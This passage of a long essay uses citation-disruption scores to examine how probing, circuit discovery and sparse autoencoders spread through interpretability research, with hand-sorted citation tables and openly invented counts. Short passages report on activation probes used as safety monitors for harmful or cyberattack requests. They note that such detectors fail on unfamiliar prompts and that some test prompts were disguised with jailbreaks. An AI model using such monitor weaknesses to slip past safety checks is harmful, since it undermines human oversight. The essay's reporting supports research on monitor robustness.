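*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews these arguments and the separate problem of whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Two of the tests it covers suggest different answers. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, and the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences designed to test this. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model by repeatedly training a linear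 probe and deleting the directions it relied on. High probe accuracy for a property did not reliably predict that removing it would greatly reduce the model's performance. The two groups studied different properties, so both may be right, but neither result justifies inferring from a probe's accuracy alone that the model uses the information.

By 2025 researchers were also building probes to monitor how people use language models. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to flag conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models at this task, using roughly a millionth of the compute. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%, so McKenzie and colleagues recommend probes as a first filter.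 Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work that led Google to deploy probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When they used a language model only for cases where the probe was uncertain, it handled fewer than 10% of prompts, and the combined system missed fewer attacks than the language model alone.

A probe used as an alarm has to predict well on new inputs, and it matters less whether the model uses the information the probe detects. But the probe may have learned something other than what its makers intended. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports three tests in which detectors of malicious prompts fell from at least 98.8% accuracy on familiar data to between 7.5% and 29.5% on an unfamiliar set of harmful requests. Hewitt and Liang raised a related concern, but neither McKenzie and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues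 cite them.

### Sorting six citing papers

Alain and Bengio's reference list has 28 entries, and counting them all without checking would give badly wrong results. One entry is an earlier version of the same paper. If a program merged the two versions but kept that entry as a predecessor, every paper citing Alain and Bengio would also count as citing a predecessor, and local displacement would be -1 whatever else those papers cited. Four more entries date from 2017 because Alain and Bengio revised their 2016 preprint. They describe part of one of these as very similar to their own earlier work, so counting it as a predecessor would probably reverse the direction of influence.

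Three of the remaining 23 references are predecessors in the same line of work. In 2011, Grégoire Montavon and colleagues compressed each layer's activations with kernel PCA and then fitted linear classifiers to them. In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues and Jeff Donahue and colleagues studied, in separate papers, how well features learned for one task work for another. The other 20 include generic references, such as the ImageNet dataset and the Keras software, and papers on other ways of interpreting networks.

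The hand sort for this lineage covers six citing papers, fewer than the rule required, and two of them are from before 2025. Besides the papers already described, it includes the survey by Barez and colleagues and *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025), which proposes formal tests for explanations of how a network works.

| Citing paper | Predecessors it shares | Type, all predecessors | Type, lineage only |
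|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Liang | Zhang and colleagues on random labels | B | F |
| Belinkov | None | F | F |
| Palumbo and colleagues | None | F | F |
| McKenzie and colleagues | None in the main text | F | F |
| Kramár and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues on adversarial examples | B | F |
| Barez and colleagues | Two papers on other interpretability methods | B | Not counted |

The lineage count leaves out the survey because a bibliography of about fifty pages could overlap with almost anything. Local displacement is (3 - 3) / 6 = 0 against all predecessors and 5/5 = 1 against the lineage. Six papers are too few to establish either figure, but they show how weak a type B link can be. The only shared reference in Kramár and colleagues' paper is a 2013 paper on inputs designed to fool a network, which has little to do with their probes.

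The link through Zhang and colleagues is stronger, and is probably the closest intellectual connection in the table. They had shown that large networks can fit random labels, and Alain and Bengio cited them as a warning that an oversized probe could do the same, which would make its readings meaningless. Hewitt and Liang turned much the same concern into a measurement. The lineage count excludes this link because Zhang and colleagues were not writing about probes.

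Missing citations also raise Alain and Bengio's lineage figure. Hewitt and Liang credit two groups of language researchers with introducing linear probes independently in 2016, and Belinkov traces the idea to two 2015 papers, one by Arne Köhn and one by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues. Alain and Bengio cite none of this work. If they had cited the 2015 papers, Hewitt and Liang's paper and Belinkov's review would both have been type B, and the lineage figure would have been (3 - 2) / 5 = 0.2. Citations between co-discoverers did lower Higgs's score.

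### When a method no longer needs a reference

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites no source where it explains how it trains a linear probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits its method of constructing a probe to a 2025 paper. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites Belinkov together with Alain and Bengio for the basic idea. Barez and colleagues cite Belinkov's review for the term and list Alain and Bengio's paper among seven that made probing popular.

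The sociologist Robert Merton called this obliteration by incorporation in 1968, meaning that a discovery becomes so familiar that nobody cites it. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) searched the text of physics papers for phrases that experts associate with a discovery. They found an average of 0.98 uncited mentions for every explicit citation. The more widely a discovery was discussed, the less likely authors were to cite its source. In three of the four topics they examined most closely, around 60% of the papers that left out the original cited another work that did cite it. Reviews and books were common substitutes.

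The effect on a score depends on which authors stop citing the original. Suppose, with invented counts, that 60 type F and 40 type B papers cite Alain and Bengio, and another 300 cite only that paper's predecessors. Now suppose that 30 of the 100 papers citing Alain and Bengio drop the citation.

| Papers that drop the citation | F | B | R | CD index | Local displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
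| None | 60 | 40 | 300 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 30 of type F | 30 | 40 | 300 | -0.03 | -0.14 |
| 30 of type B | 60 | 10 | 330 | 0.125 | 0.71 |
| 18 of type F and 12 of type B | 42 | 28 | 312 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

A type F paper that drops its citation to Alain and Bengio disappears from the calculation, since it cites no predecessor either. A type B paper that does so becomes type R. If the index counts only lineage predecessors, the second row is probably the most realistic for probing, because someone who regards a probe as a routine tool is unlikely to cite a 2011 paper on kernel methods. Alain and Bengio's paper would then look less disruptive as its method spread. If the index counts all predecessors, the third row is also possible, since an author could drop Alain and Bengio and still cite ImageNet.

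Citing Belinkov's review instead of Alain and Bengio has the same effect on Alain and Bengio's score as citing neither, because the review came later and so isn't one of their predecessors. The substitution does affect measures that score the link between the two works. Suppose that 20 papers cite only the review, 30 cite both, and 50 cite only Alain and Bengio. The link from the review to Alain and Bengio then scores (20 - 30) / 100 = -0.1. If 25 of the 50 papers that cite only Alain and Bengio cited only the review instead, the link would score (45 - 30) / 100 = 0.15. Citation disruption, which measures how far later work displaces a paper, would therefore show Alain and Bengio being displaced by an article that explains their method.

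Searching the full text of papers would recover some of the missing citations, possibly enough to change the answer. If probing had uncited mentions at the average rate for physics, the invented example would have 98 papers with uncited mentions in addition to its 100 citations. Counting those 98 papers would raise local displacement from 0.2 to (158 - 40) / 198 = 0.6 if none of them cited a predecessor, or lower it to (60 - 138) / 198 = -0.39 if all of them did. The search would also be harder than in physics, because Meng and colleagues need phrases that point to a well-defined source, and "linear probe" could refer to any of at least three papers from 2016.

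### A critique that counts as consolidating

Hewitt and Liang's paper would almost certainly score as consolidating. Papers that use control tasks are about probes, so they are likely to cite one of the many probing papers in Hewitt and Liang's reference list, or at least BERT, which is also on it. Belinkov cites both Hewitt and Liang and Alain and Bengio, as do Palumbo and colleagues, so these two papers are type B. The two monitoring papers cite Alain and Bengio but not Hewitt and Liang, so they are type R. As an illustration, these four papers alone would give (0 - 2) / (0 + 2 + 2) = -0.5.

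A consolidating score would fairly describe what happened to probing. Hewitt and Liang recommended simpler probes, rather than giving up on them, and supplied a check that researchers still use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for instance, trains control probes on altered labels and reports that all 50 of its main probes beat the controls trained on labels shuffled within each position.

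The score would miss the change in how people read probing results. Before 2019, an accuracy of 97% could pass as good evidence that a model represented parts of speech. After Hewitt and Liang, a careful reader would want to know how the same probe did on random tags. Critics have to cite the work they criticise, and researchers who accept the criticism usually cite both, so a successful correction produces the same type B papers as a minor improvement. To tell a correction from an improvement, someone would have to read the citing sentences or use a collection of labelled links like the one Muntakim and colleagues built.

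The type R papers are also hard to interpret. McKenzie et al. and Kramár et al. may have considered control tasks irrelevant to an alarm they could test directly on new data, or they may not have thought of them. Either way, the two papers would move Hewitt and Liang's negative score towards zero.

A high lineage score for Alain and Bengio would show only that people who cite them seldom also cite Montavon and colleagues or the two 2014 papers. Testing whether probes displaced kernel analysis would require a yearly count of papers that cite Montavon and colleagues without Alain and Bengio, to see whether they became rarer after 2016. The score also can't show whether probing is in decline. A better test for that is to compare citations to the early papers with the number of new papers that mention probes. If citations fall while mentions rise, probing has become standard enough that researchers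 use it without citing the early papers. If both fall, researchers are probably giving it up.

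## What would the index show for circuits?

The best-known paper on circuits would probably score as consolidating, because later authors tend to cite it together with its predecessors. Since 2022, researchers have changed how they search for circuits several times but have mostly kept the same idea of what a circuit is. A single score per paper can't separate changes in the search method from changes in the idea. A circuit paper could also look disruptive just because its authors overlooked a parallel line of work on language models.

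### From image features to attribution graphs

*Zoom In* described circuits in image models as features joined by the network's weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. If the early circuits papers displaced anything, it was more likely saliency methods than earlier research on language.

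In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nelson Elhage and colleagues still aimed to reverse engineer a network but moved to language models. Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream, which later layers can read. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that this lets researchers split the model into paths and examine what each contributes. Researchers can also divide an attention head, which moves information between words, into a part that determines which earlier word to look at and a part that determines what to copy from it. Elhage and colleagues used these ideas to explain induction heads in a two-layer model.

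In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how a real language model, GPT-2 small, completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, a natural task known as indirect object identification. According to Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, earlier causal research had mostly studied parts of models and not the whole circuit behind a task. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name. Induction heads also had an unexpected role, marking where the repeated name was. The paper changed the definition of a circuit too, using whole components such as attention heads as nodes, where *Zoom In* had used features.

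The paper also set three standards for judging a circuit. A faithful circuit performs about as well as the whole model, a complete one contains everything the model uses for the task, and a minimal one contains nothing irrelevant. On its own, the circuit kept 87% of the model's average preference for the right name. It failed the hardest test of completeness, a search for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. The search found gaps between the two almost as large as the preference itself.

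Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits. People still had to choose the task and the level of detail, but the algorithm, ACDC, worked backwards from the model's output and deleted every connection whose removal barely changed that output. One test task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC selected 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues took their definition of a circuit from Wang and colleagues and checked ACDC's results against circuits found by hand, so the new method depended on the old results.

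ACDC reruns the model for each connection it tests. Edge attribution patching, which Aaquib Syed and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, estimates the importance of every connection from two forward runs and one backward run. A refinement called EAP-IG makes the estimates more reliable. Barez and colleagues also describe the attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025. These replace some of the model's layers with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, and show how features influence one another on a single prompt. Their nodes are features again, as in *Zoom In*.

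Attribution graphs haven't replaced the older kind of circuit. Barez and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses EAP-IG to look for component-level circuits in four models.

Benchmarks such as MIB (2025) compare search methods by how faithful their circuits are, but several papers from 2026 question how much faithfulness shows. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits in six ways because changing how components are switched off can reverse the ranking of search methods. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) finds that when the same method discovers two circuits, the one with the higher faithfulness score is sometimes the worse one. In one setting, choosing the higher-scoring circuit in such cases lowered performance on new examples by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

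Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* how a faithful circuit can mislead. They mixed addition problems with a task about which box holds which object, then searched for one circuit. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored -0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the mixed circuit probably combined two mechanisms. Even within one task, when they compared circuits found on two versions of the examples, each circuit worked on the other's version in only 43 of 136 comparisons. They propose grouping similar examples, then running an existing search algorithm, unchanged, on each group.

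### Sorting the references of *Interpretability in the Wild*

Wang and colleagues list 23 references, eight of which can reasonably be counted as predecessors in the same line of research. Five belong to the circuits tradition: the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Catherine Olsson and colleagues' study of induction heads, an essay by Olah, a forum post by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum on modular addition, and *Zoom In*.

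The other three come from causal research on neural networks. Jesse Vig and colleagues (2020) measured how much of a language model's gender bias passes through particular components. Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2021) swapped activations between inputs to test whether a network's internal steps match those of a simpler causal model. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) located and edited facts in a language model, in a paper known as ROME, after its method.

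The remaining 15 references include a survey of chatbots and the papers that introduced the Transformer and GPT-2. Seven of the 15 concern interpretability, so someone else could reasonably divide the references differently.

The hand sort covers four citing papers, fewer than the rule required, and two of them predate 2025. Like the lineage count for probing, it leaves out the survey by Barez and colleagues.

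| Citing paper | Shared circuits predecessors | Shared causal predecessors | Type, lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | Elhage, Olsson, Olah's essay | Vig, Geiger, ROME | B |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe | *Zoom In*, Elhage, Olsson | Vig, Geiger, ROME | B |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Olsson | Vig, Geiger | B |
| Rai and colleagues | *Zoom In*, Elhage, Olsson | None in the main text | B |

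Local displacement is (0 - 4) / 4 = -1 whether we count all predecessors or only the lineage. If we count only the three causal predecessors, the paper by Rai and colleagues becomes type F and local displacement rises to (1 - 3) / 4 = -0.5.

The result is fragile. Even if the four papers were a random sample, an exact 95% range for local displacement would run from -1 to about 0.2. But they are not a random sample. Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the focal paper and the first paper in the table, and Saphra and Wiegreffe were writing a history of the field, so they naturally cited widely.

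A larger sample would probably still give a consolidating score against all predecessors, because researchers continue to use the task as a test case, often on the same model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, studies GPT-2 small on the task partly to allow comparison with the earlier circuit work. Anyone who studies GPT-2 is likely to cite the paper that introduced it. Wang and colleagues also cite that paper, so a later paper that cites both it and their work is type B.

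The full CD index would be even less informative. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) also argues that the index mostly reflects whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference. If so, Wang and colleagues' paper would almost certainly be compared with the one that introduced the Transformer. Their paper explains a Transformer, so it could hardly have displaced that earlier paper.

### Two communities with one technique

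Language researchers were publishing analyses of grammar inside neural networks by 2016, and in 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject. Many people who worked on circuits came from outside language research, often because they worried about the risks of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many language researchers therefore didn't know this community was growing, and that reading lists in popular guides for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often started with work from 2021 or 2022. Barez and colleagues also describe separate lines of research on related questions, sometimes using similar techniques, that later converged.

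Activation patching, the usual way of testing a circuit by overwriting its components, shows how credit can be misassigned between such communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Nanda's popular 2022 guide credits the technique to ROME, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had both applied it to neural networks in 2020. If ROME cites either group's work, a later paper that follows the guide and cites ROME but not that work counts as type F for ROME. The index would then make ROME appear to have displaced the work that introduced the technique.

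The two main circuit papers credit earlier causal work more than complaints about the field might suggest. Wang and colleagues present their technique, path patching, as a generalisation of the analysis by Vig and colleagues. Conmy and colleagues prefer swapping activations, following Geiger, to setting them to zero. Both teams had ties to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, so at least some safety researchers knew the causal work and acknowledged it.

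A paper that overlooked the causal tradition could look disruptive for that reason alone. In an invented example, 100 later papers cite a new circuit paper. Of these, 30 also cite an earlier circuit paper, 40 cite earlier causal work but no earlier circuit paper, and 30 cite neither. Another 50 papers cite earlier circuit work but not the new paper, and another 250 cite only the causal work.

If the new paper cites both traditions, F = 30, B = 70 and R = 300. If it omits the causal work, the 40 papers that cite both it and the causal work, but not the other tradition, become type F, and the 250 that cite only the causal work drop out of the calculation. The last two rows of the table assume instead that later authors don't know the causal work, so the 40 papers cite neither tradition.

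| Later authors who cite the new paper | The new paper cites | F | B | R | CD index | Local displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know both traditions | Both | 30 | 70 | 300 | -0.10 | -0.4 |
| Know both traditions | Circuits only | 70 | 30 | 50 | 0.27 | 0.4 |
| Know only circuits | Both | 70 | 30 | 300 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Know only circuits | Circuits only | 70 | 30 | 50 | 0.27 | 0.4 |

When later authors know both traditions, omitting one from a paper's references makes a consolidating paper look disruptive. When they know only circuits, the omission doesn't affect local displacement, though it still raises the CD index by removing type R papers. An old omission therefore distorts the score most after the communities have started to read each other. If interpretability researchers are converging, as Barez and colleagues believe, papers from the years of separation may come to look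 more disruptive than they were.

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* describes the opposite error, which lowers the scores of parallel discoverers who cite each other. Because of both errors, parallel groups score higher on the index if they don't cite each other.

A partial remedy would be to score the paper twice, once with its actual reference list and once with the missing earlier works added. Specialists would have to agree on which works to add, and similar ideas can arise independently. But if adding those works changes the score from positive to negative, the paper's apparent disruption comes from the omitted references.

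### A new search method for an old concept

ACDC was meant to replace a slow manual search, and Conmy and colleagues tested it against two older methods adapted from research on finding or pruning parts of networks. Replacing other search methods should raise ACDC's disruption score, but keeping the concept of a circuit should lower it.

Suppose, again with invented counts, that 100 papers cite Conmy and colleagues. Of these, 85 also cite a source of the circuit concept, such as Wang and colleagues or Elhage and colleagues, and 10 of those 85 cite one of the two older search methods as well. The remaining 15 cite none of these predecessors.

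| Predecessors counted | F | B | Local displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older search methods | 90 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Sources of the circuit concept | 15 | 85 | -0.7 |
| Both | 15 | 85 | -0.7 |

The combined figure doesn't show the change of method at all. Adding predecessors to the count can turn a type F paper into type B but never the reverse, so the combined figure can't be higher than the lower of the two separate figures. A paper that replaces a tool within a lasting framework will therefore look consolidating whenever most later authors still cite the framework. The paper by Rai and colleagues fits this pattern because it cites Conmy and colleagues together with Wang, Elhage and Olsson, but neither of the two older search methods.

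Attribution graphs would need a third row, because they also change the units that make up a circuit. A paper on attribution graphs could lead everyone to work with features instead of attention heads and still score as consolidating, if later papers kept citing *Zoom In* or Wang and colleagues for the general idea.

Scoring each group of predecessors separately helps, but it relies on authors dropping references to tools they no longer use. "Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" introduced edge attribution patching, and Conmy, who also worked on automated circuit discovery (ACDC), is one of its authors, so this is a clear case of one method replacing another. Yet Rai and colleagues cite ACDC, edge attribution patching and EAP-IG as successive steps in the development of the search, so by that count the newest method has displaced neither of the earlier ones.

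Credit for a technique can also shift to a later paper without changing the original paper's citation count. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022, but papers led by Conmy and Barez credit it to a 2023 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Both papers still cite Wang and colleagues for the circuit, so a citation database would still count both citations.

Recording which methods each paper runs, rather than which papers it cites, would better show which search method has become standard. For example, Rai and colleagues cite all three generations of the search, but they use EAP-IG for their main results and the two older methods as checks.

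## What would the index show for sparse autoencoders?

One of the two papers that made sparse autoencoders popular in 2023 would probably score as consolidating, because later authors tend to cite it together with older work on superposition or sparse coding. Authors who reject the method do this too, so a disruption index could easily miss the retreat of 2025, when several groups reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods and a leading team cut back its research on them.

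### From sparse coding to language models

Sparse coding assumes that each observation is a mixture of a few items from a long list, called a dictionary, which an algorithm learns from the data. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it in the 1990s to study how the visual cortex represents images.

The superposition hypothesis gave interpretability researchers a reason to borrow sparse coding. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues proposed that each feature has its own direction in a layer's activations and that these directions overlap. If the hypothesis is right, a layer's activations combine a few features from a long list, and finding those features is a sparse coding problem.

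Zeyu Yun and colleagues had already applied dictionary learning to a language model in 2021, and Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted early experiments with sparse autoencoders on a forum in 2022. Huben and colleagues, whose co-authors include Sharkey, say the forum post motivated their 2023 paper. In their autoencoder, x is a vector of activations, c is the list of feature strengths and x' is the rebuilt vector:

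c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x' = Mᵀc

The rows of M are the dictionary, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖x - x'‖² + α × (sum of the entries of c)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most feature strengths to zero. With a larger α, more of the strengths are zero and the reconstruction is less accurate.

To measure interpretability, Huben and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature from example texts, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict where the feature would be active. The features scored better than single neurons and several older decompositions, but their lead shrank in deeper layers and was minimal in the last. The autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also lost information. Substituting it for one layer's activations in their smallest model raised perplexity, a measure of how badly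 the model predicts text, from 25 to 40.

Bricken and colleagues published their own sparse autoencoder a few weeks later, and the method spread quickly. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Anthropic briefly released a version of Claude that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because the feature for the bridge had been turned up. Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of trained autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models, so other researchers no longer had to train their own.

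The new designs of 2024 kept the dictionary and the goal of sparse reconstruction, but most changed how the autoencoder decides which features are active.

| Design | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | May 2024 | Decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly |
| TopK | June 2024 | Keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Gives each feature its own threshold and ignores anything below it |
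| Matryoshka | December 2024 | Trains nested dictionaries, so that small ones learn general features and larger ones add specific ones |

Transcoders, which researchers also use in attribution graphs, keep the sparse dictionary but learn what a layer computes instead of copying its activations. Sharkey's group has moved further from sparse autoencoders. The blogger agarriga writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that the group gave them up for theoretical reasons and now tries to decompose a network's weights, the strengths of its connections.

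### The negative results of 2025

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still be of little practical use, so several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on specific tasks.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested methods for detecting concepts and steering models towards them. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. A method detects a concept by telling these texts apart, and steers by changing the activations so that the model works the concept into its answers. A language model rated these answers from 0 to 2.

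| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing the feature with labelled examples closed most of the gap in detection, so bad feature labels were a large part of that problem. It didn't help with steering, where the linear probe, one of the best detectors, did even worse than the autoencoder.

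In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoder features make better probes. For each of 113 binary classification tasks, they chose whichever of five standard kinds of probe did best on validation data, then repeated the selection with autoencoder probes included. With plenty of training data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and average performance on test data fell slightly. Adding autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve performance when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. Autoencoder probes also often did worse on data that differed from the training data. One feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations.

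Some results looked better at first. Autoencoder probes that read only the end of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets, and probes that pooled features from the whole text won on 19.6%. When the baseline could also read the whole text, the pooled probes' share dropped to 8.7%. In the forum post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe this as a recurring pattern and admit that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win.

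Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers had refined one another's designs for over a year, which is the kind of work that produces consolidating scores, but had made no clear cumulative progress on this task.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They used 4,046 examples for training and tested the probes on 3,850 from other datasets, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) that the probes had not seen. A linear probe was almost perfect on the new data, with an AUC of about 0.999. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could,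 but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for now, but to keep them as a tool. The autoencoders had already been useful in this project. One feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The linear probe could have learned that shortcut, so part of its success came from data that the autoencoder had helped to clean.

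These three studies are not fully independent. All of them relied mainly on Gemma Scope, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies. But both researchers had also helped design the Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, so it is hard to attribute the results to outsiders' dislike of the method.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four sparse autoencoder designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance in the data.

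### The case for keeping them

Sam Marks, who had built circuits from autoencoder features, objected in the comments on Google DeepMind's post that probing was a poor test. He argued that even an autoencoder that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce better probes, because classifiers that rely on only a few concepts may not generalise better. He was more interested in removing a misleading cue from a classifier when no labelled data isolate the cue. Team members replied that they had also considered several other failed applications and a growing list of faults in the autoencoders. They argued that good uses should be easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped.

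Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) gave the most direct answer to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the automatic labels with human ones by matching features to the tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had given their posts. They also chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several subjects, the autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters and had scored about 0.6 in AxBench. Prompting still worked better.

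Their result makes AxBench's steering scores look too pessimistic, but the procedure keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags on each forum. The result therefore shows that some well-labelled features can steer, not that an autoencoder will have a good feature for whatever concept a user needs. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench, which uses its own list of concepts. Prompting improved with the simpler Stack Exchange labels, and LoRA might have too.

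The blogger agarriga calls the retreat an overcorrection. The post concedes that autoencoders explain only about 80% of the variance in activations and never helped with the author's own research. But many of the features are interpretable, and the author thinks better engineering could fix much of the rest.

By late 2026 sparse autoencoders are still in use, but researchers expect less of them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, lists papers that apply them to document retrieval, steering and the removal of unwanted knowledge, along with one on their theoretical limits. Barez and colleagues catalogue persistent faults, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. Huben and colleagues hoped in 2023 for a complete list of a model's features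 that could be used to guarantee the model would not do something dangerous, and this hope has weakened the most. The case for using autoencoders to explore a model or dataset and suggest hypotheses remains stronger, though simpler methods can sometimes do that too.

### Critics and defenders both count as type B

Huben and colleagues list 28 references, eight of which are predecessors in the same line of work. Two are by Olshausen and Field, one by Honglak Lee and colleagues presents faster sparse coding algorithms, and two cover the mathematics of sparse representations. The other three are the 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues, the 2022 forum post and *Toy Models of Superposition*. The remaining 20 references include generic ones, such as those for the language models and text collection used in the experiments, and interpretability papers on other subjects, such as *Zoom In*.

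The hand sort covers five citing papers from 2025 and 2026, about half as many as the rule required. Of the two not yet mentioned, *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes a change to training, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tries to explain features through the model's weights. The sort excludes the survey by Barez and colleagues, as the earlier lineage counts did.

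| Citing paper | Lineage predecessor it shares | Attitude to sparse autoencoders | Type, lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Finds them uncompetitive | B |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Yun and colleagues | Finds no consistent advantage | B |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Defends them | B |
| *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* | The 2022 forum post | Tries to improve them | B |
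| *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Studies their features | B |

Local displacement is (0 - 5) / 5 = -1, whether we count all predecessors or only the lineage. Even if the five were a random sample, an exact 95% range would run from -1 to about 0.04.

The lineage result also depends on whether *Toy Models of Superposition* counts as part of the lineage, since it proposes the hypothesis behind the method but not the method. If it were excluded, Jørgensen and Hansen's paper would be type F. Their paper credits sparse autoencoders to Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes, which Huben and colleagues do not cite. That omission could make the focal paper look more disruptive than it was.

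Three of the five papers in this tiny sample list the focal paper under Cunningham's name and two list it under Huben's, so a program would have to merge the two versions.

The third column of the table has no effect on the score. AxBench and the reply to it reach opposing conclusions, but each adds one type B paper. AxBench mentions the paper by Huben and colleagues only in passing, as an example of finding concepts without labelled data, and tests autoencoders that other people trained. A program that looked for hostile wording around the citation would miss AxBench's criticism of sparse autoencoders.

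The index may not count Google DeepMind's decision at all. The team didn't think the results suited a paper, so they published the decision in a forum post, and a database that doesn't cover the forum would have no record of it.

### A consolidating score while users leave

An example with invented numbers shows how far a paper's score can diverge from the state of its method. Suppose 70% of the papers that use a sparse autoencoder cite both the focal paper and a predecessor, and 30% cite the focal paper without a predecessor. Critics tend to explain where a method came from before they reject it, so suppose 90% of them cite both. Suppose also that most users abandon the method over three years.

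| Year | Papers using the method | Papers rejecting it | F | B | Local displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 31 | 79 | -0.44 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 22 | 78 | -0.56 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 50 | -0.67 |

The number of users falls by 80%, and the paper looks more consolidating every year. Someone who took a consolidating score to mean researchers were building on the method would conclude that its position was getting stronger. If critics cited predecessors at the same rate as users, local displacement would be -0.4 in all three years and would not show the change.

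Researchers who stop working on sparse autoencoders without writing a critique are even harder to detect. Their later papers either drop out of the calculation or, if they still cite *Toy Models of Superposition*, count as type R, which leaves local displacement unchanged.

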